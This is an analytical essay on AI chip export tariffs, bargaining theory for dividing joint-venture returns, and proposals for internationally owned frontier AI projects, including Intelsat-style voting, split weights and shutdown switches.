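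The tariff also covers only a narrow range of speeds around the H200 and a similar AMD chip. A Rubin chip has about nine times the total processing performance of an H200, so the Rubin chips for Narvik would not be subject to the tariff under the January terms even if Nvidia sent them through Texas. An ally that bought H200 servers from an American warehouse might have to pay the tariff, since the exemptions are mainly for use within the United States, but it could avoid this by buying from a supplier outside the country.

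Allies do have reason to watch the policy. When Trump announced the tariff, he said he might later impose a broader one on semiconductors, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Taiwan's quota of tariff-free chips is valuable mainly because of that threat.

### Is security for sale?

Critics of both arrangements argue that charging for a dangerous export doesn't make it safe. If H200s would help the Chinese military, the United States should not sell them at any tariff, and if they wouldn't, there is no security reason to charge for permission. A percentage also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. This is consistent with the critics' concern,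 though he may have been responding to political pressure rather than the prospect of tariff income.

The administration defends the sales mainly on strategic grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that China should get chips good enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology, but not the best ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a "disservice to our country". Trump justified the payments by arguing that the public should get something when the government lets a company make a profitable sale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested extending the 15% model to other industries.

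The argument about dependence has not held up well so far, because Beijing restricted the imports to avoid becoming dependent. The argument about a fair return for the public is reasonable, but it supports taxing Nvidia's profits rather than charging for licences. Corporate tax would raise money from sales to Norway as well as China and would not depend on who gets a licence. The income of about $600 million is also tiny beside the federal budget, so it is unlikely to have driven the policy. The greater danger is that officials who have accepted money for one licence will find it harder to refuse the next buyer who offers it.

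Investment has not always brought partners better treatment, though they may conclude from the Emirates' example that it does. The Emirates promised matching investment and moved to a better export group in July 2026. Singapore's state funds had also invested heavily in American AI, including in Anthropic, but Singapore was put on the list of risky destinations in November. The difference may be that Abu Dhabi tied its money to chip licences from the start. It may also be that American officials had found a suspected smuggling case in Singapore, and if that was the reason, more investment would not have helped.

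## Which rule for dividing the returns would the partners accept?

The different treatment of the Emirates and Singapore suggests that there is no agreed rule linking what a partner contributes to what it receives. The table lists the main candidates.

| Rule | Who gets more | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital invested | Partners that put in the most money | Undervalues a supplier whose product money can't replace |
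| Use of the system, as in the satellite organisation Intelsat | Partners that use it most | A partner may supply a lot and use little |
| Guaranteed workshare | Firms in the states that pay | The best supplier may be in another state |
| Competitive bidding, as in the F-35's "best value" contracts | The cheapest or best firms | A state with weak firms can pay and win little work |
| Bargaining power | Partners the others can't do without | A partner's share falls when a substitute appears |
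| Need | Poorer partners | Partners with good alternatives may leave |

The partners would accept only a rule that gives each group of them at least what that group could earn by leaving. Dividing the returns by capital or need alone can easily fail to do this.

### Work in proportion to payment

The European Space Agency (ESA) has the best-known guarantee of workshare, called geographic return or "fair return". For each member state it calculates

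return coefficient = share of the value of contracts ÷ share of contributions.

A state's coefficient is its firms' share of the contracts divided by its share of the contributions, so a state that pays 10% and wins 7% has a coefficient of 0.7. *Annex V* of ESA's founding convention, which the Japanese space agency JAXA has published, sets an ideal coefficient of 1 and requires a floor of at least 0.8. Contracts for technologically interesting work count for more. ESA formally reviews the figures every three years. If a state is below the floor, the agency's head must propose a way to correct this within a year under the normal contract rules. If that fails, the next proposal must put correcting the shortfall ahead of those rules.

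ESA must also use competitive bidding, except where this conflicts with its other industrial aims, according to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*. Critics say the guarantee makes projects slow and expensive. A 2024 report for the European Union by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing the guarantee, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. ESA takes about 33 weeks to process a contract and NASA 18, according to CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026), though geographic return is only one possible reason for the difference.

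ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, replied that the rule was "very fundamental", according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. SpaceNews reports that member states had warned that some countries might contribute less without it. Both sides may be right, since a rule can waste some of the money and still be the reason governments contribute.

ESA has tried a variant for new rockets, in which companies choose their partners freely and governments then adjust their contributions to match the results. In August 2026 it signed contracts worth €543.6 million with two German companies and one Spanish one. Parsonson (2026) reports in *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts* that member states had decided how much each company would get. Germany is paying for most of the German contracts and Spain for most of the Spanish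 one, according to ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026). Each country's money still goes mostly to its own firms, but ESA doesn't have to move work between countries to achieve that.

Such a guarantee would be hard to apply to AI hardware. South Korea's memory makers don't need one, and a country without a memory plant couldn't take on 5% of memory production at a sensible cost. The coefficient also measures revenue rather than profit or skills, as the American 40% share in the FS-X fighter did.

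### Splitting the gain between two partners

The mathematician John Nash took a different approach and asked what two rational bargainers should expect from a deal. Let *x* be what each partner gets from the deal and *d* what it would get without one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, picks the division that makes the product of the two gains,

(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂),

as large as possible. When the partners can pay each other in money, each gets its no-deal income plus half the surplus.

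The Norwegian site owner and the cloud company in the earlier example could earn $20 million and $60 million alone and $100 million together, so working together yields a surplus of $20 million. If the owner gets $5 million of the surplus, the product of the gains is 5 × 15 = 75. If each gets $10 million, the product is 10 × 10 = 100, the maximum. The owner therefore gets $30 million in all and the cloud company $70 million. GE and Snecma's equal division of revenue would match this rule if the two had equal costs and equally good alternatives.

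Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. The partners leave no joint gain unused, partners in identical positions get equal gains, and removing options they would not have chosen does not change the division. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different conditions and derives a rule that gives each partner a gain in proportion to the most it could have gained.

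Suppose a law caps the site owner's gain at $12 million. Nash's rule still gives the owner $10 million, because the cap only removes deals the two would not have made. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule divides the gains in the ratio 12 to 20, so the owner gets $7.5 million. Neither answer is wrong, and each partner will argue for whichever rule's conditions favour that partner.

Nash also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020) adds a measure of the licensor's strength based on the number of alternatives:

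strength = 1 − (number of licensors ÷ number of licensees),

with a minimum of zero. A single licensor facing four possible licensees has a strength of 0.75, and a second acceptable licensor lowers it to 0.5. Applied to high-bandwidth memory, with three makers and four large American chip designers, the formula gives the makers only 0.25. Yet SK Hynix was very profitable in 2025, probably because buyers wanted more memory than the three firms could make. Counting firms is a poor guide when capacity is scarce.

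### Three partners

With three or more partners, some of them can make a deal without the rest. Suppose a leader L, a chokepoint supplier E and a financier F could earn these invented amounts:

| Who takes part | Joint earnings |
| --- | --- |
| L alone | 20 |
| L and E | 80 |
| L and F | 30 |
| L, E and F | 100 |
| Any group without L | 0 |

The Shapley value pays each partner its average contribution. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines the partners joining one at a time in random order. If *v* is what a group can earn, then

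share of partner *i* = average of [*v*(earlier arrivals and *i*) − *v*(earlier arrivals)].

Three partners can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | L adds | E adds | F adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L, E, F | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| L, F, E | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| E, L, F | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| E, F, L | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| F, L, E | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| F, E, L | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **58.3** | **33.3** | **8.3** |

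E gets four times as much as F because L can earn far more with E than with F. How much money E spent doesn't matter.

The core is the set of divisions under which no group would earn more by leaving together. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea in 1881, and game theorists revived it in the 1950s. Here L must get at least 20, L and E together at least 80, and L and F together at least 30, so F can get at most 20 and E at most 70. The Shapley division is in the core, since it gives L and E together 91.7, more than the required 80.

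Now suppose F supplied half the capital and took half the earnings, 50. L and E would keep 50 between them but could earn 80 by leaving, so dividing the earnings by capital alone would break up this coalition. Something similar happened in Spain, where a 2014 law made news aggregators pay publishers for links and excerpts. According to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), Google News could not cover the payments and closed there.

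Partners can also hold a coalition together with a fine for leaving or a bonus for staying, as Strass (2024) explains in *Cooperative Games*, a set of lecture slides. In the example, a fine of 30 on L and E or an outside payment of 30 to them would be just enough to keep them in. Sometimes no division is stable without a fine or bonus. If any two of three partners could earn 80 without the third, the whole group would need at least 120 to give every pair that much, but it earns only 100.

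The core rules out some divisions but allows many others. It even includes the division that gives L all 100, because E and F earn nothing without L. A leader with an essential technology can therefore offer its partners very little without giving any group a reason to leave. The Shapley value is a better guide to what partners would think fair, but nothing forces the leader to pay them that much.

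The Shapley value also shows why data centre hosts tend to earn little. Shapley's own example has one landowner and several labourers, but the same calculation applies to a leader and four equally good sites. Suppose the partners would jointly earn 0 with no sites, 50 with one, 80 with two, 95 with three and 100 with four. The leader gets 65, the average of those five figures, and each host gets 8.75. If the hosts competed on price, each would get only the 5 that the fourth site adds.

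### When the leader learns to replace a supplier

Suppose that, in the three-partner example, L learns to do most of what E does, so it can earn 60 alone and 80 with either partner. All three together still earn 100.

| | L | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley share before | 58.3 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| Shapley share after | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Most the partner can get in the core, before | 100 | 70 | 20 |
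| Most the partner can get in the core, after | 100 | 20 | 20 |

E loses more than two thirds of its income, although it works as well as before and the coalition produces no more than it did. L gains 21.7 a year just by being able to manage without E, so L might pay for plants that it never needs to run at full capacity. The plants are also insurance, because if a war or an earthquake stopped E's production, L would still have 60, rather than the 20 it would have had before.

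Moving chip production to the United States could weaken Taiwan's position. A TSMC plant in Arizona makes the United States less dependent on production in Taiwan, but it still depends on TSMC, which owns the plant and knows how to run it. Taiwan's government therefore loses bargaining power sooner than the company does. If an American competitor such as Intel learned to make the same chips equally well, both would lose bargaining power. ASML is safer for now because the new plants need its machines wherever they are.

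A supplier can lose much of its share when just one competitor appears. In another of Shapley's examples, some traders own a left glove, others own a right glove, and a pair is worth $1. With one owner of each kind, each gets 50 cents. If a second owner of a right glove joins, the right-glove owners get about 17 cents each and the left-glove owner gets about 67 cents.

This division is not in the core, because the owner of the left glove and either of the others together get about 83 cents and could make $1 without the third trader. In a competitive market, the price of right gloves would fall to zero. Shapley's value still gives their owners something because, when there are too many of one kind of glove, its owners could agree to hold some back.

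Suppliers therefore want to sign long contracts before the leader can replace them. Suppose L could replace E after five years by spending 60 on plants. Over ten years, E would average 21.7 a year, and L would average 63.2 after paying for the plants. If L instead signed a ten-year contract with E and did not build the plants, and F still received 8.3 a year, any payment to E between 21.7 and 28.5 a year would leave both L and E better off. Once the plants exist, L has little reason to offer this contract. A government that wants the plants as insurance will build them anyway, and then the contract protects E's income only until it expires.

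### Fixed fee or royalty?

A licensor can charge a partner a fixed fee for its technology or a royalty on each unit the partner sells. *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (Kamien and Tauman, 1986) finds that a fixed fee is better for both the inventor and consumers when the inventor doesn't make the product itself. *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model* (Wang, 1998) shows that a royalty can be better for a licensor that competes with its licensee.

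The model in *Licensing with capacity constraint* by Colombo, Filippini and Sen (2020) shows why. Suppose the market price is 100 minus the number of units sold. The leader can make units at no cost, while its partner's cost per unit is 30 without the leader's technology and zero with it. The leader charges as much for the technology as the partner will accept.

| | No licence | Fixed fee of 933 | Royalty of 30 per unit |
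| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units the leader makes | 43.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Units the partner makes | 13.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Market price | 43.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Leader's income | 1,878 | 2,044 | 2,278 |
| Partner's profit | 178 | 178 | 178 |

Under a fixed fee, the partner can produce as cheaply as the leader, and the stronger competition lowers the price for both. Under the royalty, each unit still costs the partner 30, so the leader collects money without facing stronger competition, and customers pay 30% more than under the fee. The partner earns the same either way, but its government should prefer the fee, because the partner then makes two and a half times as many units and probably employs more people.

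But a leader that can't produce much itself would earn more from a fixed fee than from a royalty. With capacity for only 10 units, it would earn 1,575 from a fee and 1,500 from a royalty. In this example, the fee earns more when capacity is below 15 units. An American developer short of chips or power may therefore do better to sell a partner the technology for a fixed sum.

Colombo and colleagues find that a leader with enough capacity should not license its technology at all if the technology is so good that the leader could charge a monopoly price and still drive the partner out of the market. Along with security, this may help explain why the leading developers don't license their best weights to competitors.

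That result depends on each extra unit costing the same to produce. Fauli-Oller and Sandonís (2022), in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly with increasing marginal costs*, assume instead that each extra unit costs more than the last. Splitting production between the firms then saves money, but a royalty loses part of that saving because it leaves too much production with the licensor. If costs rise steeply enough, the licensor prefers a fixed fee for large innovations and a royalty for small ones. AI may fit this case in places where the cheapest power and sites are already taken.

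Real contracts often combine an upfront fee with a royalty. Qualcomm, an American company that sells phone chips and licenses patents, charged many phone makers both, according to *Why a Non-Discriminatory Royalty Surcharge Is Not Chip-Neutral* (2026). The royalty was typically 5% of the phone's price, up to $20, so a phone maker would owe $15 on a $300 phone and $20 on an $800 phone. Apple paid $7.50 per phone.

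Hosted access to an AI model works like a royalty, since customers pay by use and the developer can count every request. A partner that paid once for the weights could undercut the developer on each sale. So developers have a commercial reason to prefer hosting, besides the risk of theft.

### Promises about later shares

Most partners have to pay before they receive anything. Suppose a host spends $5 billion on a data centre because an American company has promised rent of $700 million a year. If the next-best tenant would pay only $400 million, the American company can demand a cut to $450 million once the centre is built, and the host will do better to accept. A host that expects this won't build, even if the project would have benefited both.

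A contract helps if a court can enforce it, but a court may be unable to do so when the leading state backs out, as Washington did when it suspended its technology deal with Britain. L also has more reason to break its promise once it can replace E, because it then gains 21.7 a year by cutting E's share to 10.

**Equity** gives the partner a share of whatever the leader gains. If E had bought 30% of L in advance, it would receive 24 of L's 80 plus its own 10, for a total of 34, slightly more than the 33.3 it earned before L could replace it. E would not have to prove that anyone had broken a promise. But minority shareholders can't make a company pay dividends, and E would have to buy the shares before their price reflected L's plans.

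With **escrow**, L must stand to forfeit an asset worth more than it could gain by breaking the deal. That gain is about 108 if L's promise to E has five years to run. The parties also need a condition that an outsider can check. ESA's new rocket contracts, for example, unlock funding for operational launches only if the companies reach orbit by the end of 2027. A condition such as "fair access to frontier models" would be much harder to judge.

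**Mutual dependence** needs no third party. While L cannot replace E, E's departure would reduce the coalition's earnings from 100 to 30, so L has a strong reason to keep its word. Once it can, earnings would fall only to 80. E is protected for as long as it is hard to replace, so a chokepoint supplier has a reason to keep its best know-how at home and to keep improving its product. ESA's members have a similar safeguard, because a government that gets too little work can contribute less to the next programme.

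### What the numbers leave out

These rules depend on what each smaller group of partners would earn, which L, E and F can only estimate. They can observe the 100 they earn together, but each has a reason to exaggerate its alternatives. If L and E could earn only 60 without F, rather than 80, F's Shapley share would rise from 8.3 to 15. The partners could argue for years over which figure is right because they have no way to test it.

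Firms and states also want different things. The Shapley value assumes that the partners can measure their gains on one scale and pay each other freely. Memory makers and cloud companies can do this in dollars. Taiwan's government can't easily name a sum that would compensate it for weaker American protection, and a payment to TSMC's shareholders, many of them foreign, wouldn't compensate the government. A division that every firm accepts may still fail because one of their governments refuses it.

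The calculation also assumes that threats do little harm to the side that makes them. Shapley notes that the economist John Harsanyi found a way to allow for threats that do more, but lost trust is hard to measure. Suppose L and E threaten to leave F out unless it accepts 3.3 instead of 8.3. If F gives in, they together gain 5 a year. If F walks away, they lose 11.7, so the threat is worth making only if the chance of F walking away is below 30%. A purely commercial financier would probably accept the 3.3, but a government might not, especially if its voters had heard about the threat.

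## How would a jointly owned AI project divide control and returns?

Several researchers have proposed that the United States and its allies, or the allies alone, jointly develop and own frontier AI. A commonly cited precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. From 1964 its members owned the satellites jointly and used one formula to divide costs, votes and returns.

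### Intelsat's formula

Each member of Intelsat had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership, returns and votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study of artificial general intelligence (AGI) governance by the research group Forethought, reports that negotiators based quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American quota.

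Forethought puts the original US quota at 60.1%, but the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) has 61.0%. The 19 original quotas add up to 100% only with the higher number. New members could take up to 17% between them, which would shrink the founders' quotas in proportion. A quota of 61.0% would fall to 50.6%, close to the 50.5% floor that Forethought reports. A quota of 60.1% would fall to 49.9%, and the United States would lose its majority.

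That majority was enough for routine decisions. For 14 kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the United States needed at least 12.5 points from other members. The European founders held 30.5 points, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so Europe could block a major decision by voting as a bloc. On some urgent matters the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, and the United States could then overrule Europe if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

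The founders expected to spend $200 million, of which the United States would pay $122 million and Norway $800,000. Everyone paid the same rate to use the satellites. Part of that charge repaid the capital with a return, and members received this money in proportion to their quotas. Suppose this part came to $20 million in a year. Norway, with a quota of 0.4%, would receive $80,000. If it also accounted for 0.4% of use, it would pay $80,000 toward this part and break even. If it accounted for 1%, it would pay $200,000, and the extra $120,000 would go to members that used less than their quota.

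Intelsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It divided contracts in proportion to countries' quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, so a country with weak firms had no guaranteed minimum of work, unlike at the European Space Agency.

Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites. The treaty excluded data on rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

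### How the American majority ended

The United States got these favourable terms within two years of passing the law that created COMSAT. In return, it promised to renegotiate later. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink by then, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in 1973. It tied each member's investment share to its actual use of the system, but capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used it. It also created an assembly in which each state had one vote and major decisions needed a two-thirds majority. COMSAT lost its management role by 1979.

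Intelsat was jointly owned, but American arms export rules still made it hard for the organisation to get technical information from military satellite programmes, according to Forethought. Such rules could also make it hard for a joint AI project to share technical information with its own foreign staff, since the June 2026 order against Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees in the United States.

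The American monopoly on rockets caused more trouble. A 1965 presidential directive barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. France and Germany had no rocket of their own for their two Symphonie satellites, and the United States agreed to launch them only for experimental use, not as a commercial competitor to Intelsat. The first went up in 1974. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979 and later took a large part of the commercial launch market. European governments had wanted a rocket since the early 1960s, but the conditions on Symphonie gave them another reason not to depend on the United States. Japan had a similar reason to write its own software for the FS-X fighter.

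Intelsat still did what its founders wanted. It launched a satellite within a year and covered the world by 1969, and the rival Soviet system stayed small. But it is a mixed precedent for an AI project, because the United States gave up its majority after nine years and its partners built the one technology it had refused to share.

### A partnership that the United States runs

Belfield's allied partnership, described in a paper written in 2024 and posted in 2025, would leave the United States with more control than it had in Intelsat. It is modelled on the F-35 programme, which allies joined in tiers. A country that paid more would get more technology, better chances to bid for work and earlier access to the models. The US government would make the decisions after consulting its allies and the companies. They could object or leave, but Belfield thinks they are unlikely to get formal votes,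 because the US government would not want to risk deadlock or being outvoted.

The project's members would start by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and training one model as a pilot. If that went well, they would pay for a bigger model, and so on every year or two. The training sites would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security.

Members could use the finished model over a network. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state, which would adapt the model and sell access there. Belfield compares this second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to monitored power stations. Unlike fuel, however, weights are not used up, so a licensee that secretly copied them could use them indefinitely.

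Belfield ranks this partnership above a purely private or purely American project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The partnership has no formula for dividing the returns. The companies could profit, and the United States would get first access and the largest benefit, so an ally would have to negotiate its share before paying.

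### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill follows Intelsat much more closely in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, even though TSMC is based there, to make it easier for China to join later.

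Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, and the project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. The table shows how $100 billion of distributed profit would be divided under the proposed shares.

| Shareholder | Share | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | $52 billion |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | $15 billion, on average $1.9 billion each |
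| Countries in good standing | 10% | $10 billion |
| Other buyers, including companies | 23% | $23 billion |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't train very large models without permission and doesn't attack members. These countries would split half of the 10% equally and the other half by population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, each would get about $26 million plus about 60 cents per inhabitant. Norway would receive roughly $29 million and India roughly $900 million. Norway could also buy shares from the last group, and a 2% stake would bring it $2 billion.

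Countries in good standing would get 10% of the profit without paying for it, so investors would supply all the capital and get the other 90%. If the project cost $500 billion, the United States would pay about $289 billion and the other eight founders together would pay about $83 billion. The Dutch government's share would be far below the Shapley share of a supplier as hard to replace as ASML, although ASML would still be paid for its machines.

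### Votes, split weights and off switches

The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as the central idea, because the project could move quickly while allies still had real influence over a few decisions. Those decisions, which include the values built into the AI, the release of a model and the choice of developer, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

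MacAskill doesn't specify whether the two thirds is of all shares or only of those that carry votes, and the difference matters a great deal because companies could buy shares but not votes. If all 100 points count and no other government votes, the United States would need another 14.7 points from the other founders, nearly everything they have. If only voting shares count, its share of the vote would rise as companies bought in. If companies held 22 points, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two thirds, and could win any vote by itself.

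The founders' consent would then be the only restraint on the United States. MacAskill's main text requires that consent, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the requirement. Governments that adopted the draft as written could accidentally remove the allies' main protection.

MacAskill adds technical safeguards against an American takeover. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding state a part, so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

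Splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than a running model. Processors need the unlocked weights to run the model, so a government that controls the building might be able to extract them unless the hardware prevents it. MacAskill proposes the split only "if technically feasible" and calls the whole plan a tentative best guess.

### Buying shares instead

Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, without setting up a new organisation. The US government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom describes the present situation as a rough version of this, and Qatar's and Singapore's stakes in Anthropic fit that description.

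A shareholder's portion of the votes could differ greatly from its portion of the dividends. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept common AI rules could buy the other two. Suppose a company has 79 class A shares, 20 class B and one class C. The class A owners get 79% of the dividends but 6% of the votes, while the class C owner gets 1% of the dividends and 78% of the votes. A foreign fund that wanted influence as well as income would need class B or C shares.

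Taxes also make this less attractive to foreign governments, as Bostrom concedes. If a company made $100 billion before tax, the US government would take $21 billion at the federal rate of 21%. A foreign fund that owned 2% of the company would then receive at most $1.58 billion, compared with $2 billion from the same share of a joint project that paid no American tax.

Ownership would remain very unequal under open investment. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90–0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be 0.96, so open investment would be slightly more equal. Some readers objected that the plan would give founders and early investors a huge windfall. Bostrom replied that governments could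 tax very large gains more heavily.

### A project without the United States

In the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, "bridge powers" (countries with considerable AI talent and computing power, but not enough to compete alone) would pool both at a few core sites. Member governments would supervise an appointed leadership that could act quickly. Members might all get the same licensing rights to the models, or rights in proportion to the money, chips, data and people they contributed. The founders would decide which, so Canada, for example, can't work out from the blueprint what its contribution would earn.

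In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in the large clusters that Epoch AI had counted, compared with 1.08 million in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it would cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford this, since the European Union already plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each.

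However, most of the chips would come from American companies, and Washington could refuse to license their export. A project meant to end dependence on the United States could therefore start only if the US government did not block it.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who gets the returns | Where the computing is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belfield's allied partnership | US government, after consulting | No formula, but the United States gets most | United States |
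| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | United States on most matters, with six of nine founders needed on major ones | Shareholders, with 10% for countries in good standing | Half in the United States, half in other founding states |
| Bostrom's open investment | Company boards and voting shareholders, under US regulation | Shareholders, after US tax | Wherever the companies build, ideally in several countries |
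| Bridge powers' project | Member governments and an appointed leadership | Members, equally or by contribution | A few core sites in member states |

### Does the United States need its allies' money?

Belfield expected frontier AI to become too expensive for almost every company. A training run of 10²⁹ operations, possible by 2030, would require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and allies could share the cost.

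American companies have since shown that they can raise such sums themselves. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The $83 billion from eight allied founders in the earlier example would cover about six weeks of that spending. The United States doesn't need allied governments' money at present, but they could become more important if lenders lost confidence, because the companies borrow part of what they spend.

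Training has also needed less computing than many outsiders assumed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, which would cost around $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

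Belfield acknowledges that major improvements in algorithms would greatly weaken the case for a joint project. But the final training run is only part of a developer's costs, which also include experiments, staff and the computing that serves customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

More efficient training causes a separate problem for MacAskill's plan, which requires members to get permission for training outside the project only above 10²⁷ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a tenth of that computation, so the company could have kept working at the frontier without permission. The project could lower the limit, but it would then have to supervise many more companies. Kaplan's account is good news for the bridge powers, because one of Europe's planned sites could handle a run of 10²⁶ operations, though that alone wouldn't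 give them the methods that made Anthropic's runs so efficient.

Supporters of an American-led project give other reasons for including allies. Belfield argues that allies hold most of the chip supply chain and that a project that includes several governments would be less likely to take reckless risks. MacAskill thinks cost-sharing matters most if American leaders expect AI to be about as important as electricity. If they expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, they would pay almost anything, but allies would also be more willing to threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. The supply chain is a better argument than cost-sharing, because the United States can borrow money but cannot quickly replace ASML or SK Hynix. Bostrom's plan avoids the question of cost-sharing, since private investors and existing public funds would pay.

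### Would the leader keep its promises after success?

The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate on atomic energy, and to continue after the war unless both agreed to stop. Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act in 1946, a year after the project succeeded. Britain then built its own bomb at great expense.

Bostrom argues that shares would protect foreigners better than a treaty. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the law. But the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue. Wealthy and influential Americans would own the same shares, so they would oppose a seizure out of self-interest.

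This is a good argument about money, but compensation can be very slow. In Bostrom's own example, the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million in 1980. Property rights also don't guarantee access. In June 2026 the US government cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's two best models without taking anyone's shares. A Singaporean fund would have kept its stake in the company, but hospitals in Singapore would have lost access to the models.

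MacAskill relies more on physical control. Suppose the joint project earns $100 billion a year and its profit is proportional to the computing power it runs. If the United States seized everything on its soil and the allies kept the rest, the United States would have half the computing power and earn $50 billion, slightly less than the $52 billion it would get by keeping to the deal. If all the sites were in the United States, as Belfield proposes, it could seize them and earn the full $100 billion. The location of the data centres could therefore matter more than the wording of the treaty.

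That calculation assumes the American government cares mainly about income. A government that expected AGI to give it lasting military superiority might accept a much larger financial loss. But it would still need the unlocked weights, which is why MacAskill combines the two safeguards.

The founding countries would need to decide how many governments it takes to shut the project down. MacAskill gives the leaders of every founding country access to the off switches but doesn't say whether one government could use them alone. Bostrom describes a system in which several countries regularly send coded messages to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by staying silent, but five could not. If fewer countries were needed to stop the machines, the project would be harder to seize,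 but it would be easier for a government to blackmail the others by threatening a shutdown. A government that had seized a site might replace its control system, so the switches may only delay a takeover.

Allies would have the least protection under Belfield's proposal. They could leave, but by then the United States would have the sites, the staff and the newest model. If licensed bodies in their countries already had a copy of the weights, the allies would at least keep a working older model.

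Promises to renegotiate may not help either. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Europe gained from Intelsat's renegotiation because the American lead had shrunk. If AGI widened the American lead, allies would have less bargaining power at the second negotiation than at the first. Forethought's study raises the possibility that the United States would then also be less willing to trade away later influence. Allies would do better to settle their later rights at the start, while the United States still needs their machines and chips.

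The bridge powers' project depends on American promises only for its chips, but some members would host its core sites. If the best cluster were in France, the other members would have to trust France, and they could need the same switches and split weights.

### Would companies give up their own projects?

The US government faced a similar problem in 1960, when the telephone company AT&T announced plans for its own satellite system. The government created COMSAT instead and divided its shares equally between telecommunications companies and the public. It could do this partly because it controlled all the rockets and had paid for much of the early satellite research.

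AI companies own the leading models and are worth far more than any satellite business was in 1960. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their valuations from the first half of 2026 would cost about $1.8 trillion. Belfield rejects nationalisation partly for this reason. Instead, the partnership would get the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them, and resell them when the next generation arrived. Companies could keep developing smaller models or join the project and share in its profits.

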